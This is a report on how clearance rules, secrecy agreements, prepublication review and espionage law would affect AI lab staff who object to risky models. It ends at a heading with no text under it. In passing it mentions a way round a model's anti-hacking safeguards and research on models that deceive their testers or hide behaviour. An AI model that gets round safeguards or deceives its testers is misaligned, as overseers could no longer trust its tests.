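Companies that hold classified information follow 32 CFR Part 117, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, enforces for most contractors. A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. An agency with classified work to offer, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the lab. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a jobs site for cleared workers, DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. DCSA publishes no processing time.

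The lab then names a facility security officer, an official in charge of detecting insider threats, and a senior manager responsible for the whole arrangement. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the security officer and the insider threat official must be US citizens. Investigators examine all three, along with any other executives DCSA selects.

A company can also put its secret work in a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent company's executives from it. An employee of the subsidiary who disagreed with her managers might want to complain to the parent's chief executive. The chief executive could have the power to dismiss those managers but no right to hear the classified facts behind her complaint.

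DCSA also reviews foreign ownership. The company must declare foreign shareholders with 5% or more, foreign directors, and large debts or revenues from abroad. Frontier labs would have a lot to declare, since Gulf state funds have invested in several of them. If officials see a risk, they can ask for measures ranging from a board resolution that denies the investor access to secrets to an agreement that transfers the investor's votes to approved American citizens. Before some companies under these agreements can receive nuclear weapons information or the most closely held intelligence, the agency that controls that information must also consent, as ISOO explains.

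Every cleared company runs an insider threat programme, in which security staff look for signs that someone with access might harm national security. They can combine personnel files, computer logs and reports from colleagues, and must pass adverse information about cleared employees to the government, although under the regulation they should not report rumour or innuendo. If a researcher has quarrelled with her managers, works late and downloads an unusual number of test results, it would be hard to tell from the logs whether she is preparing to steal them or writing a memo about a dangerous model.

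A lab with a facility clearance needs separate government approval to keep classified material on its premises. Staff who work with that material must do so in rooms with controlled entry and alarms, on computers cut off from the internet. They leave their phones outside the most secure rooms.

### What the employee goes through

An employer must nominate an employee for a clearance; she cannot apply on her own. The regulation requires employers to nominate as few people as they need. The employee fills in Standard Form 86, which covers her homes and jobs over the past ten years, her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. She must also disclose whether an employer has fired her, or disciplined her for misconduct, in the past seven years. Lying on the form is a crime.

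Investigators then check records and, for higher clearances, interview her and people who know her. They may read her public social-media posts but may not ask for her passwords. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by LawAI, a research group on law and AI, gives typical waits of several months for a Secret clearance and six months to more than a year for a Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence. If the government classified a lab's research, some of its safety team might wait a year to read the results they were supposed to check. Officials can grant interim access, but they can withdraw it without giving the employee a right of appeal.

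Officials judge each file against 13 guidelines, which the director of national intelligence issued in 2016:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour, where it is criminal or exposes someone to blackmail;
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
- handling of protected information, use of information technology, and outside activities.

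Clearance adjudicators consider the whole person, so an old offence does not necessarily rule someone out, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. LawAI expects the clearance rules on drug use to disqualify or discourage some specialists, especially in Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

Cleared staff used to be reinvestigated every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, automated systems now check their criminal, financial and other records throughout their employment. *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020), the Pentagon notice that introduced the current regulation, extended to contractors' cleared staff the duty to report foreign travel and foreign contacts. Those contacts include close or continuing relationships with foreigners, which makes the rule awkward in a field where close colleagues may be foreign.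 Cleared staff must also report colleagues whose behaviour raises doubts about whether they should keep their access.

### What could count against an objector

No guideline covers disagreement with an employer or with government policy. The guideline on allegiance concerns people who support violence or other illegal means of influencing the government, so an employee does not fail it by signing a petition against military AI. But several common forms of objection are close to things an official may consider.

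| What the employee does | Could it count against her clearance? |
|---|---|
| Argues with managers who are allowed to know the facts | No |
| Signs an open letter that contains only public information | Not in itself |
| Refuses an assignment | Not in itself, though refusing to follow security rules could |
| Joins a protest | Not if it is lawful, but she must report an arrest |
| Criticises her employer after promising in writing not to | Possibly, as a broken commitment to an employer |
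| Advises a think tank that publishes on defence or protected technology | Possibly, as an outside activity |
| Copies protected test results to her home computer | Yes, even if she shows them to nobody |
| Gives a journalist the company's trade secrets | Yes, even if they are unclassified |

A clearance makes it riskier for staff to leak ordinary company secrets, because the guideline on protected information covers a company's proprietary information as well as the government's secrets. Any researcher who leaks a training method risks her job and a lawsuit, but one with a clearance also risks losing access to classified work at every other employer.

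The employer's account of a dismissal can also affect her later clearance applications. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its policies on sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. The three published a letter giving their own account. If they applied for clearances in the next seven years, they would have to disclose the dismissals and persuade an official that the company had been wrong or had exaggerated. The official might believe them, but few people would want to apply from that position.

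A cleared employee must tell her security office if a journalist unofficially approaches her for classified or legally protected information, even if she gives him nothing. She need not report a conversation about her views on AI regulation. But a journalist investigating a secret project is likely to ask for secrets, so an employee who follows the rule could end up reporting a call she hoped would help her expose a problem.

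Most people who lose a clearance lose it for reasons unrelated to objecting, such as unpaid debts, drug use or lying on the form. This suggests that an objector has little to fear when officials apply the rules in good faith. But the guidelines cover so much of private life that an official who wanted to remove her might find an unreported trip or an old debt, and could then cite a genuine rule.

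### How the government withdraws access

The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of a drinking problem and past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed. It then dismissed him because every job at the base required a clearance. Egan appealed to the board that hears federal employees' complaints. The court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not judge whether Egan was a security risk. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance."

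*Egan* makes it hard to challenge a clearance decision in court. An employee who says that officials punished her for objecting wants a judge to compare their stated reason with the facts, and the ruling prevents judges from making much of that comparison. The government argues that someone must predict who will betray a secret, and that judges have less information than officials and are not responsible for the damage if they are wrong. Courts have still heard some constitutional claims, and a federal statute forbids officials from using clearances to punish protected disclosures.

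Contractors' employees have a stronger right to a hearing than readers might infer from *Egan*. William Greene, an engineer and executive at an aircraft company, lost his clearance and his job in 1953 because of statements from informants he never got to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. The next year Dwight Eisenhower signed Executive Order 10865, which still applies. Under the order, an employee receives written reasons, as detailed as security permits, and may answer them. She can appear in person with a lawyer, at her own expense, and can usually question the witnesses against her.

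For most industrial workers, a judge in the Defense Department hears clearance cases, and an appeal board can review the result. The Energy Department has its own process. Its rules, published on eCFR, cover contractors' staff, so they would probably apply to researchers at a state AI laboratory modelled on Los Alamos. In either system, an employee has to show that her access is clearly consistent with national security, which is harder than showing that she has done nothing wrong. A department head can also personally deny her a hearing if holding one would endanger national security.

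A clearance hearing protects only an employee's eligibility, and her access to a particular project also depends on need-to-know. A manager can move her to another team and tell the security office that she no longer needs the information. She keeps her clearance, so she has nothing to appeal. A lab could also exclude staff before secret work began by nominating only those who had caused no trouble. The government would not have refused the others, since the lab would never have submitted their names.

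Dismissal can also end a pending case. Under the Defense Department's procedure, the case normally stops when the employee no longer needs access, unless a hearing has begun, a judge has already decided, or the government had suspended her clearance and she asks in writing to continue. Suspension comes before any hearing and can last for months. A researcher who cannot enter the building or read her own results for that long loses most of her influence over the model, even if she later wins.

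Presidents have also withdrawn clearances from critics. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency and vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, where Krebs then worked, pending a review. Krebs resigned a week later, saying the fight was his and not the company's. SentinelOne had fewer than ten cleared employees, so a frontier lab with hundreds would have a far stronger reason to part with a critic, whatever its managers thought of the criticism.

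Courts sometimes stop such orders. In December 2025 a district judge in Washington provisionally blocked an order withdrawing the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But Zaid had his own practice, so he did not depend on an employer that might lose contracts while he sued.

### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the Second World War and afterwards advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme. In 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and gave him a letter listing two dozen allegations. Nearly all concerned his past ties to communists, which officials had known about for years, and the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen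 bomb.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The hearing was unfair to Oppenheimer. The FBI had tapped his telephone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers. The commission's lawyer used secret documents that the defence could not see, and Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room during classified testimony. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission then voted four to one against him. Its majority said it was not punishing his opinions, and based its decision on his associations and character.

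Some evidence supported the charge about character. In 1943 Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about a friend who had mentioned a way to pass information to the Soviet Union, and he admitted the lie at the hearing. The modern guidelines would also treat such a lie as serious. Yet the commission already knew of the episode when it reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. The main change after that review was in his standing with people who wanted the hydrogen bomb.

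Oppenheimer's clearance was due to lapse with his consulting contract on 30 June 1954, one day after the Atomic Energy Commission voted on it. The physicist Isidor Rabi had told the hearing board that "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period." Rabi was defending Oppenheimer, because officials could have ignored his advice without disgracing him. For an objector today, being quietly dropped is the greater danger. Letting the contract end would have silenced Oppenheimer inside the government just as well, and left no transcript for anyone to criticise.

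In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, then secretary of energy, vacated the commission's decision against Oppenheimer because the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. Her order cleared his name, but he had been dead for 55 years, so it could not restore his influence on the weapons programme.

### Staff who are not American citizens

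Non-citizens cannot get a US security clearance, even if they have lived in the country for decades. At most, they can receive a limited access authorisation, which DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and is cancelled when that project ends. According to a Defense Department checklist that ATO Pathways reproduces, the person must have a rare skill that the project urgently needs, and there must be no available citizen with that skill who has or could get a clearance.

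A lab could make that case for a few exceptional scientists but hardly for half a department. The Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure overstates the share who could not get clearances, since some are Americans who studied overseas and others have become citizens. The labs do not publish their own figures. Even a much smaller share would include many people who know the models well enough to notice when something is wrong.

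Foreign staff also have more to lose by objecting. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. If her limited access ends with a project, she can lose it without her manager accusing her of anything. She may then have to accept whatever unclassified work he offers or look for another sponsor.

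Staff in London would go through British vetting. Clearance for regular access to Secret material normally requires about five years' residence in the United Kingdom, and clearance for Top Secret about ten. Some foreigners can get the Secret clearance. A British clearance does not by itself give access to American secrets, because the US government must first agree to release them to Britain. Someone who loses a British clearance can appeal within their department and then to an independent panel, but the panel only advises the head of the department.

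### The letter of 12 June 2026

The government has already cut foreign researchers off from frontier models without classifying anything. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He gave no reason and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

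Anthropic's foreign staff lost access along with its foreign customers. The company could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed the government was reacting to a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and thought other public models could find the same software flaws. It has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its evidence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and says Amazon's chief executive passed it to officials.

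On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 had been shut down for eighteen days.

The legal basis for the export controls was weak in places. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had also treated remote use of software as not being an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown does find some factual basis for officials' fear that foreign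 military intelligence services might use the models, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

The order gave employees less procedural protection than a clearance system does. Someone who loses a clearance gets written reasons and usually a hearing, but Anthropic's foreign staff got neither, because the order was addressed to the company and applied to them as a group. A foreign safety researcher who had found a flaw in Mythos 5 on 11 June could not have retested it for two weeks, although nobody had accused her of anything. Just Security warns that the department could do the same to any lab's next model. It also cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

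### The case for screening, and how to limit it

The fear of insiders is well founded. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, alleging that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. He had copied the files into a notes application and saved them as PDFs to avoid detection, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Mint reports that a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. A duty to report foreign travel and outside work might have exposed Ding sooner, since he went to China twice for his ventures. Closer monitoring of what staff copied, whatever their nationality, might also have exposed him sooner.

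The evidence is less clear in a newer case. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, and on 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. OpenAI had seen no sign that he took model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), but Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of such technology a serious threat to national security. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*.

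By November the prosecutors were more cautious, telling the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November they added that investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, Alex Tse, saw no "spy story" for the moment and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports. Alfozan may not contact OpenAI employees before trial, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to illegal interception of conversations, and the trial is due to begin in January 2027.

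Even if the charge is true, the case does not clearly support excluding foreigners from models. Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020, and export rules generally do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so an order like the June letter would not have covered him. A clearance requirement would have kept him off secret work, but it would also have excluded every other permanent resident. Securing the room is the more direct remedy. The room had no camera when someone installed the device, and a rule against personal electronics would also apply to an American who wanted to record a meeting.

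Just Security proposes a middle course that screens staff according to the damage they could do. Most foreign employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. Staff who use unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons and hacking, would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous vetting afterwards. Labs would log the prompts and outputs of powerful internal models, since a model can produce controlled information on request.

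This would let far more foreign researchers keep working than either a clearance requirement or an order like the June letter. Much of the safety staff would also face closer scrutiny than their colleagues, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is one of the activities that call for deeper checks. Chinese researchers might lose that work anyway. US policy is to refuse them licences for military technical data, so Just Security expects labs to keep some of them away from weapons-related tests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also recommends vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, although the experts consulted for the paper did not rank it among the ten most important security measures.

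The hardest question is what to tell someone who fails vetting. California law lets employees request copies of certain background reports that outside firms prepare for their employers. Tom Lyons, who works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it describes. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, perhaps as part of the vetting help the White House memorandum offers. It also suggests that Congress override the California rules for a few sensitive jobs.

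Lyons has a point, since a real spy who read the assessment would learn how investigators had found him. But an innocent researcher who was not allowed to read it could not correct its mistakes. If she lost access to the model soon after criticising a launch, she could not tell whether the government had found a worrying contact or her manager had used the recommendation as an excuse. Giving her written reasons, with the sensitive parts removed, and an appeal to someone outside the lab would reduce that danger. Government contractors' employees have had much the same protection since 1960.

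## Duties of silence: secrecy agreements, publication review and criminal law

A newly cleared researcher must sign a secrecy agreement with the government before she sees any classified information. Her confidentiality agreement with the lab stays in force, so she must now keep secrets for both the lab and the government, and the government can punish a breach more harshly than the lab can.

### A company's agreement and the government's

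The government's secrecy agreement is Standard Form 312. Under the rule published on eCFR, federal employees and the staff of contractors, licensees and grantees all sign the same form. A researcher would therefore make the same promise under classified research, at a contractor-run state laboratory or in an agency project. Under classified sales, only the few employees who handle secret material would sign it.

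The signer promises never to give classified information to anyone unless she has verified that the government allows that person to receive it, or an official has authorised the disclosure in writing. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask before disclosing it. The promise covers unmarked and spoken information, as well as information that meets the standards for classification while officials are still deciding whether to classify it. A researcher who had signed the form could not safely publish a finding during the 30 days an agency has to decide. She would not have to fear every remote possibility, however. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 32 CFR 2003.20*, an older version of the rule, excused a signer if only "pure speculation" suggested that the information was classified.

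A company's agreement usually protects a trade secret only until the secret becomes public. Under *Standard Form 312* (2013), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the duty of secrecy lasts for life, even after a leak to a newspaper, unless an authorised government representative releases the signer in writing.

A lab can fire an employee who breaks her confidentiality agreement, sue her for damages, and ask a court to stop her from saying more. The government can also ask for a court order, withdraw her clearance, and prosecute her. It can take any money she makes from an unauthorised disclosure, because she assigned that money to the government when she signed its secrecy agreement.

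Both agreements leave some room to report wrongdoing. A 2016 federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. For classified information, ODNI's *Agency Information Collection Activities* announced a new section 10 of the form, required by a 2012 whistleblower law. Under this section, the signer's promise does not override existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general, or use other whistleblower protections. The section creates no new rights, so it does not help an employee whose complaint no statute protects.

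Staff on a government agency's project might also have to sign a form covering unclassified information. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring standards for federal agencies, published a draft in May, *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026). It covers all "non-public, confidential, or proprietary" information, including internal operations and material prepared before a decision. The office cited leaks about immigration raids and a planned military raid on Venezuela. It says the form adds no new restrictions and preserves the right to make protected disclosures. Each agency would choose whether to use the form, and a signed copy would follow the employee between federal jobs.

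Protect Democracy (2026) and other organisations strongly opposed the draft and disputed that it merely restates existing duties. A safety researcher would have reason to share their concern, because her memo advising against a launch is material prepared before a decision, whether or not it contains a secret. The Office of Personnel Management had not decided what should happen to staff who refuse to sign, and asked the public for suggestions.

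### Permission to publish

Some people who have held secrets must also submit their writing to the government before they publish it, a duty called prepublication review. The review is meant to catch secrets that an author includes by mistake, so it applies even to authors who are sure they have revealed nothing.

The courts first approved publication review in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti had left the CIA and was offering publishers an article and a book about the agency. The federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that his secrecy agreement was enforceable and that he must submit his writing to the CIA for review. But he could still criticise the agency like any other citizen, and it could remove only classified information it had not officially disclosed and had to answer within 30 days. His book appeared in 1974 with blank spaces for the 168 cuts the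 CIA had insisted on.

Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who had served in Saigon, published *Decent Interval* (1977) without submitting it to the agency for review. In it he accused the agency of bungling the American evacuation and abandoning Vietnamese people who had helped it. The government sued him for breaking his promise to submit the manuscript, but did not allege that the book revealed any classified information. A trial judge ordered him to obey the promise in future and hand over his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Snepp v. United States*.

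An appeals court let Snepp keep the profits, but in 1980 the Supreme Court took them away again by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument. The Court thought the CIA might have to reveal more secrets if it were required to prove its losses, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, objected that Snepp had not earned the money by revealing confidential information. Under the ruling, an author who skips review can lose the profits even from a harmless book. A lab employee who posts a resignation letter for free would have no profits to lose, but she could still face a court order and lose her clearance.

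An author who submits a manuscript for review can ask a judge to examine the cuts. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the D.C. Circuit decided for itself whether the CIA had good reasons to censor a former officer's article, while giving weight to the agency's expertise. It upheld the cuts. An author might do better against cuts that are less well justified, but would still have to pay for the lawsuit and wait for the result.

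Five former officials and military officers later challenged the whole publication review system. One of them, Melvin Goodman, said the CIA had taken eleven months to review his book and had cut text to avoid embarrassment. Another, Richard Immerman, appealed the cuts to his history of the CIA and got roughly 80% of the deleted text restored. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), Judge Niemeyer accepted that the rules would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, which gave the five the right to sue. But the court unanimously upheld the rules as a reasonable way to protect secrets. Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel because agencies ask for a wide range of writing but remove only a small part of it.

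The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that represented the five plaintiffs, told the Supreme Court that the review system had grown dramatically since *Snepp* and rested on a cursory footnote in that decision. The Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*. The funnel is a fair answer to the complaint that agencies read too much, provided they read it quickly. It does little for someone objecting to a launch, because a warning that clears review after the launch has lost most of its value.

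Whether a lab's staff would have to submit their writing depends on which agency they worked with and what they saw. Standard Form 312 contains no general duty to submit. People who receive intelligence in the most restricted category, called sensitive compartmented information, sign a further form that does. They promise for life to submit anything that might be derived from that information, including fiction. Some agencies add rules of their own:

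| Agency | What it asks people to submit | How long it aims to take |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence subjects on which the author saw secrets | 30 days, longer for complex work |
| Defense Department | Official information about military or national security matters | Authors should allow 10 working days for articles and 30 for books |
| NSA | Anything that might contain information not approved for release | 25 days |
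| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |

As Niemeyer explains, the Pentagon's rule covers contractors as well as employees. It would apply to many researchers whose lab did secret work for the military, even if they had never seen intelligence. Separate rules forbid cleared companies to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without the agency's approval. A lab manager could therefore lawfully stop a critical paper by not asking for that approval, even if no official had objected to the paper.

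### When a disclosure is a crime

The main criminal law on leaks is the Espionage Act of 1917, which predates the modern classification system. Section 793 of the federal criminal code, which comes from that Act, punishes anyone who wilfully gives "information relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it. If the leaker passes on knowledge instead of a document, prosecutors must also show that she had reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The maximum sentence is ten years for each offence. Section 798, which covers codes and communications intelligence, carries the same maximum and might apply to a researcher who worked on the NSA's secret tests. Under section 1924, an employee or contractor who knowingly takes classified documents home without permission can go to prison for up to five years, even if she shows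 them to nobody.

Section 793 does not require the information to be classified, although a classification marking helps prosecutors show that the government was guarding it. A defendant can argue that the information was already public or was unrelated to national defence, but she cannot escape conviction by proving that the public needed to know it. When Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the judge did not let him tell the jury why he had done it. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, before the jury reached a verdict.

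Reality Winner's situation was closer to that of lab staff, because she worked for a private contractor to the NSA. In 2017 she sent a news site a classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems. She pleaded guilty and received a sentence of five years and three months. Americans had an obvious interest in knowing about attacks on their elections, but the report also described how the NSA had learned of them. A public-interest defence would have let a jury weigh that interest against the exposure of the NSA's methods. Supporters of the present law fear that such a defence would encourage every employee with access to secrets to decide for themselves which ones to publish.

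*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that agencies often prefer to punish leakers administratively, because a trial can confirm a secret or expose further ones. A researcher could therefore lose her clearance and her career without a trial. She also could not count on avoiding prosecution, since the government she had criticised would decide whether to charge her.

### Staff in London

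British law has no public-interest defence either. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies its strictest rule to members of the intelligence services and to anyone a minister notifies because their work is connected with those services. They commit a crime if they disclose anything about intelligence that they learned through that work, even if the disclosure does no damage. For other government contractors, prosecutors must generally prove that the disclosure was damaging. A Google DeepMind engineer working on a Ministry of Defence contract would normally be in this second group, but a minister could bring her under the stricter rule by notifying her. The maximum sentence under the Act is two years.

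The prosecution of David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, tested the strict rule. He had given documents to a newspaper in 1997. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he could not argue in his defence that he had acted in the public interest. It found the ban compatible with the right to free expression because he could have taken his concerns to certain officials or asked for permission to publish, and could have challenged a refusal in court. Shayler doubted that any of those officials would have acted on his concerns. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

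The criminal rule also weakens the protection British employees usually have. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a report does not count as a protected disclosure if the person commits an offence by making it. A London employee might be able to rely on that Act to ignore Google's lifetime ban on criticism, but not to publish a secret test result. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence, but the National Security Act that Parliament passed in 2023 does not include one. Its penalties are much heavier, up to life imprisonment, but its offence of disclosing protected information requires a link to a foreign power.

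### Can the government classify a private lab's research?

All of these duties matter more if the government can classify what a lab discovers with its own money. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the classification order still in force, covers such research only if the government gains ownership or control of it, and it does not define control. A contract could give the government control, for instance by letting an agency decide who sees the results. If a lab signed no such contract and trained a dangerous model on its own, an official could not classify its research just by declaring it important to national security.

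However, the government can classify its own knowledge about a private model, as it does with the NSA's test for "covered frontier models". A lab's researchers could measure the same hacking ability and freely discuss their score inside the company, while the government's score was secret. Someone who had seen both scores would have to be careful when explaining why she trusted one more than the other.

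Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if putting them together reveals something secret. A cleared employee who lists a model's training date, its unusual customer and the team that has stopped publishing might disclose a secret programme, even if none of those facts is classified on its own.

Two rules in the classification order would help an objector. Officials may not classify information to hide illegality or avoid embarrassment, and they must leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether it needs protection. An official who knowingly classifies information in breach of the order can face a reprimand or dismissal, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. An employee can challenge a classification internally, but not for a document she must submit for prepublication review. If officials cut a paragraph from her article, she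 must use the appeal procedure for publications instead.

The ban on classifying basic scientific research does not cover work clearly related to national security. It would probably protect a mathematical result about how neural networks learn, but not a test of whether a model can break into power stations. Much safety research falls between these two cases. For example, a general method for finding hidden behaviour in models might also reveal how to hide it better, and an official could cite that risk to justify secrecy.

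The public may need to know about a finding even if it is properly classified. The order allows officials to declassify information in exceptional cases where the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* (2016) objects that the order provides no formal way for anyone to ask officials to consider this. The usual challenge is about whether information meets the standards for classification. A safety finding that would help attackers meets them, even if the people exposed to the model might strongly want to know about it.

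Two statutes already apply to private work. One is the Atomic Energy Act, whose category of Restricted Data covers the design and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except for information officials have declassified. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it is created, so the Act already affects AI safety. A lab that asks its model for help with a nuclear bomb might receive Restricted Data in the answer, even if the lab has no government contract and nobody there has a clearance. Anthropic has dealt with this problem by letting the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons test Claude in a classified setting. Anthropic's uncleared staff may therefore be unable to see the detailed results.

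Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the patent office issues a secrecy order when an agency thinks that publishing a patent application would harm national security. The order lasts a year and can be renewed, and an inventor who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to two years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. Davida benefited from an employer that was willing and able to defend him in public, but a lab that depended on secret contracts might decide that one researcher's invention was not worth a dispute with the government.

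### Treating AI research like nuclear data

Congress could close the gap by creating a category like Restricted Data for AI. Mark and Scher examine such a system, in which agencies could classify sensitive AI research wherever it took place, and anyone who published it would face penalties similar to those for other classified information. They want to stop dangerous methods from spreading to terrorists or rival states, and compare advances in algorithms to the nuclear science behind the bomb. They think the president could not create the system alone, because agencies would need new authority from Congress.

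The First Amendment's protection of free speech is the main obstacle. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, since people write and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the model weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads as an argument. They cite a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won the right to publish his encryption program, though it set no binding precedent. If they are right, the government could restrict copies of the weights fairly easily, but would have much more trouble forbidding a researcher to explain in plain English how the model deceives its testers.

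An order that forbids speech before it happens is called a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Writing in September 2025, they thought the government would struggle to meet this test for AI research because nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power as clearly as that of nuclear weapons. Such evidence could change a judge's mind, but it would have to concern the particular research the government wanted to suppress, since fear of AI in general would justify suppressing almost anything.

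A judge did once accept this kind of argument. In March 1979, in *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Warren thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed such orders, which gave him firmer legal ground than the government had offered for blocking the Pentagon Papers.

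The restraint lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's ideas as secret from birth, so both sides can still cite the case. It shows that a judge might silence people who never signed a secrecy agreement, and that secrecy is hard to maintain when others can work out the same facts. Several frontier labs pursue similar research at once, so an AI secret might come out just as quickly.

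These constitutional doubts mainly protect people who have not signed a secrecy agreement. Since *Snepp*, anyone who signs one has largely given up the right to challenge it as a prior restraint. A lab doing classified research would have every cleared employee sign, so the government would seldom need to defend a broad AI secrecy law against the people who knew most. It would need such a law to silence a university researcher who had repeated the experiment, or an employee who had left before the secret contract began.

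### A resignation statement, sentence by sentence

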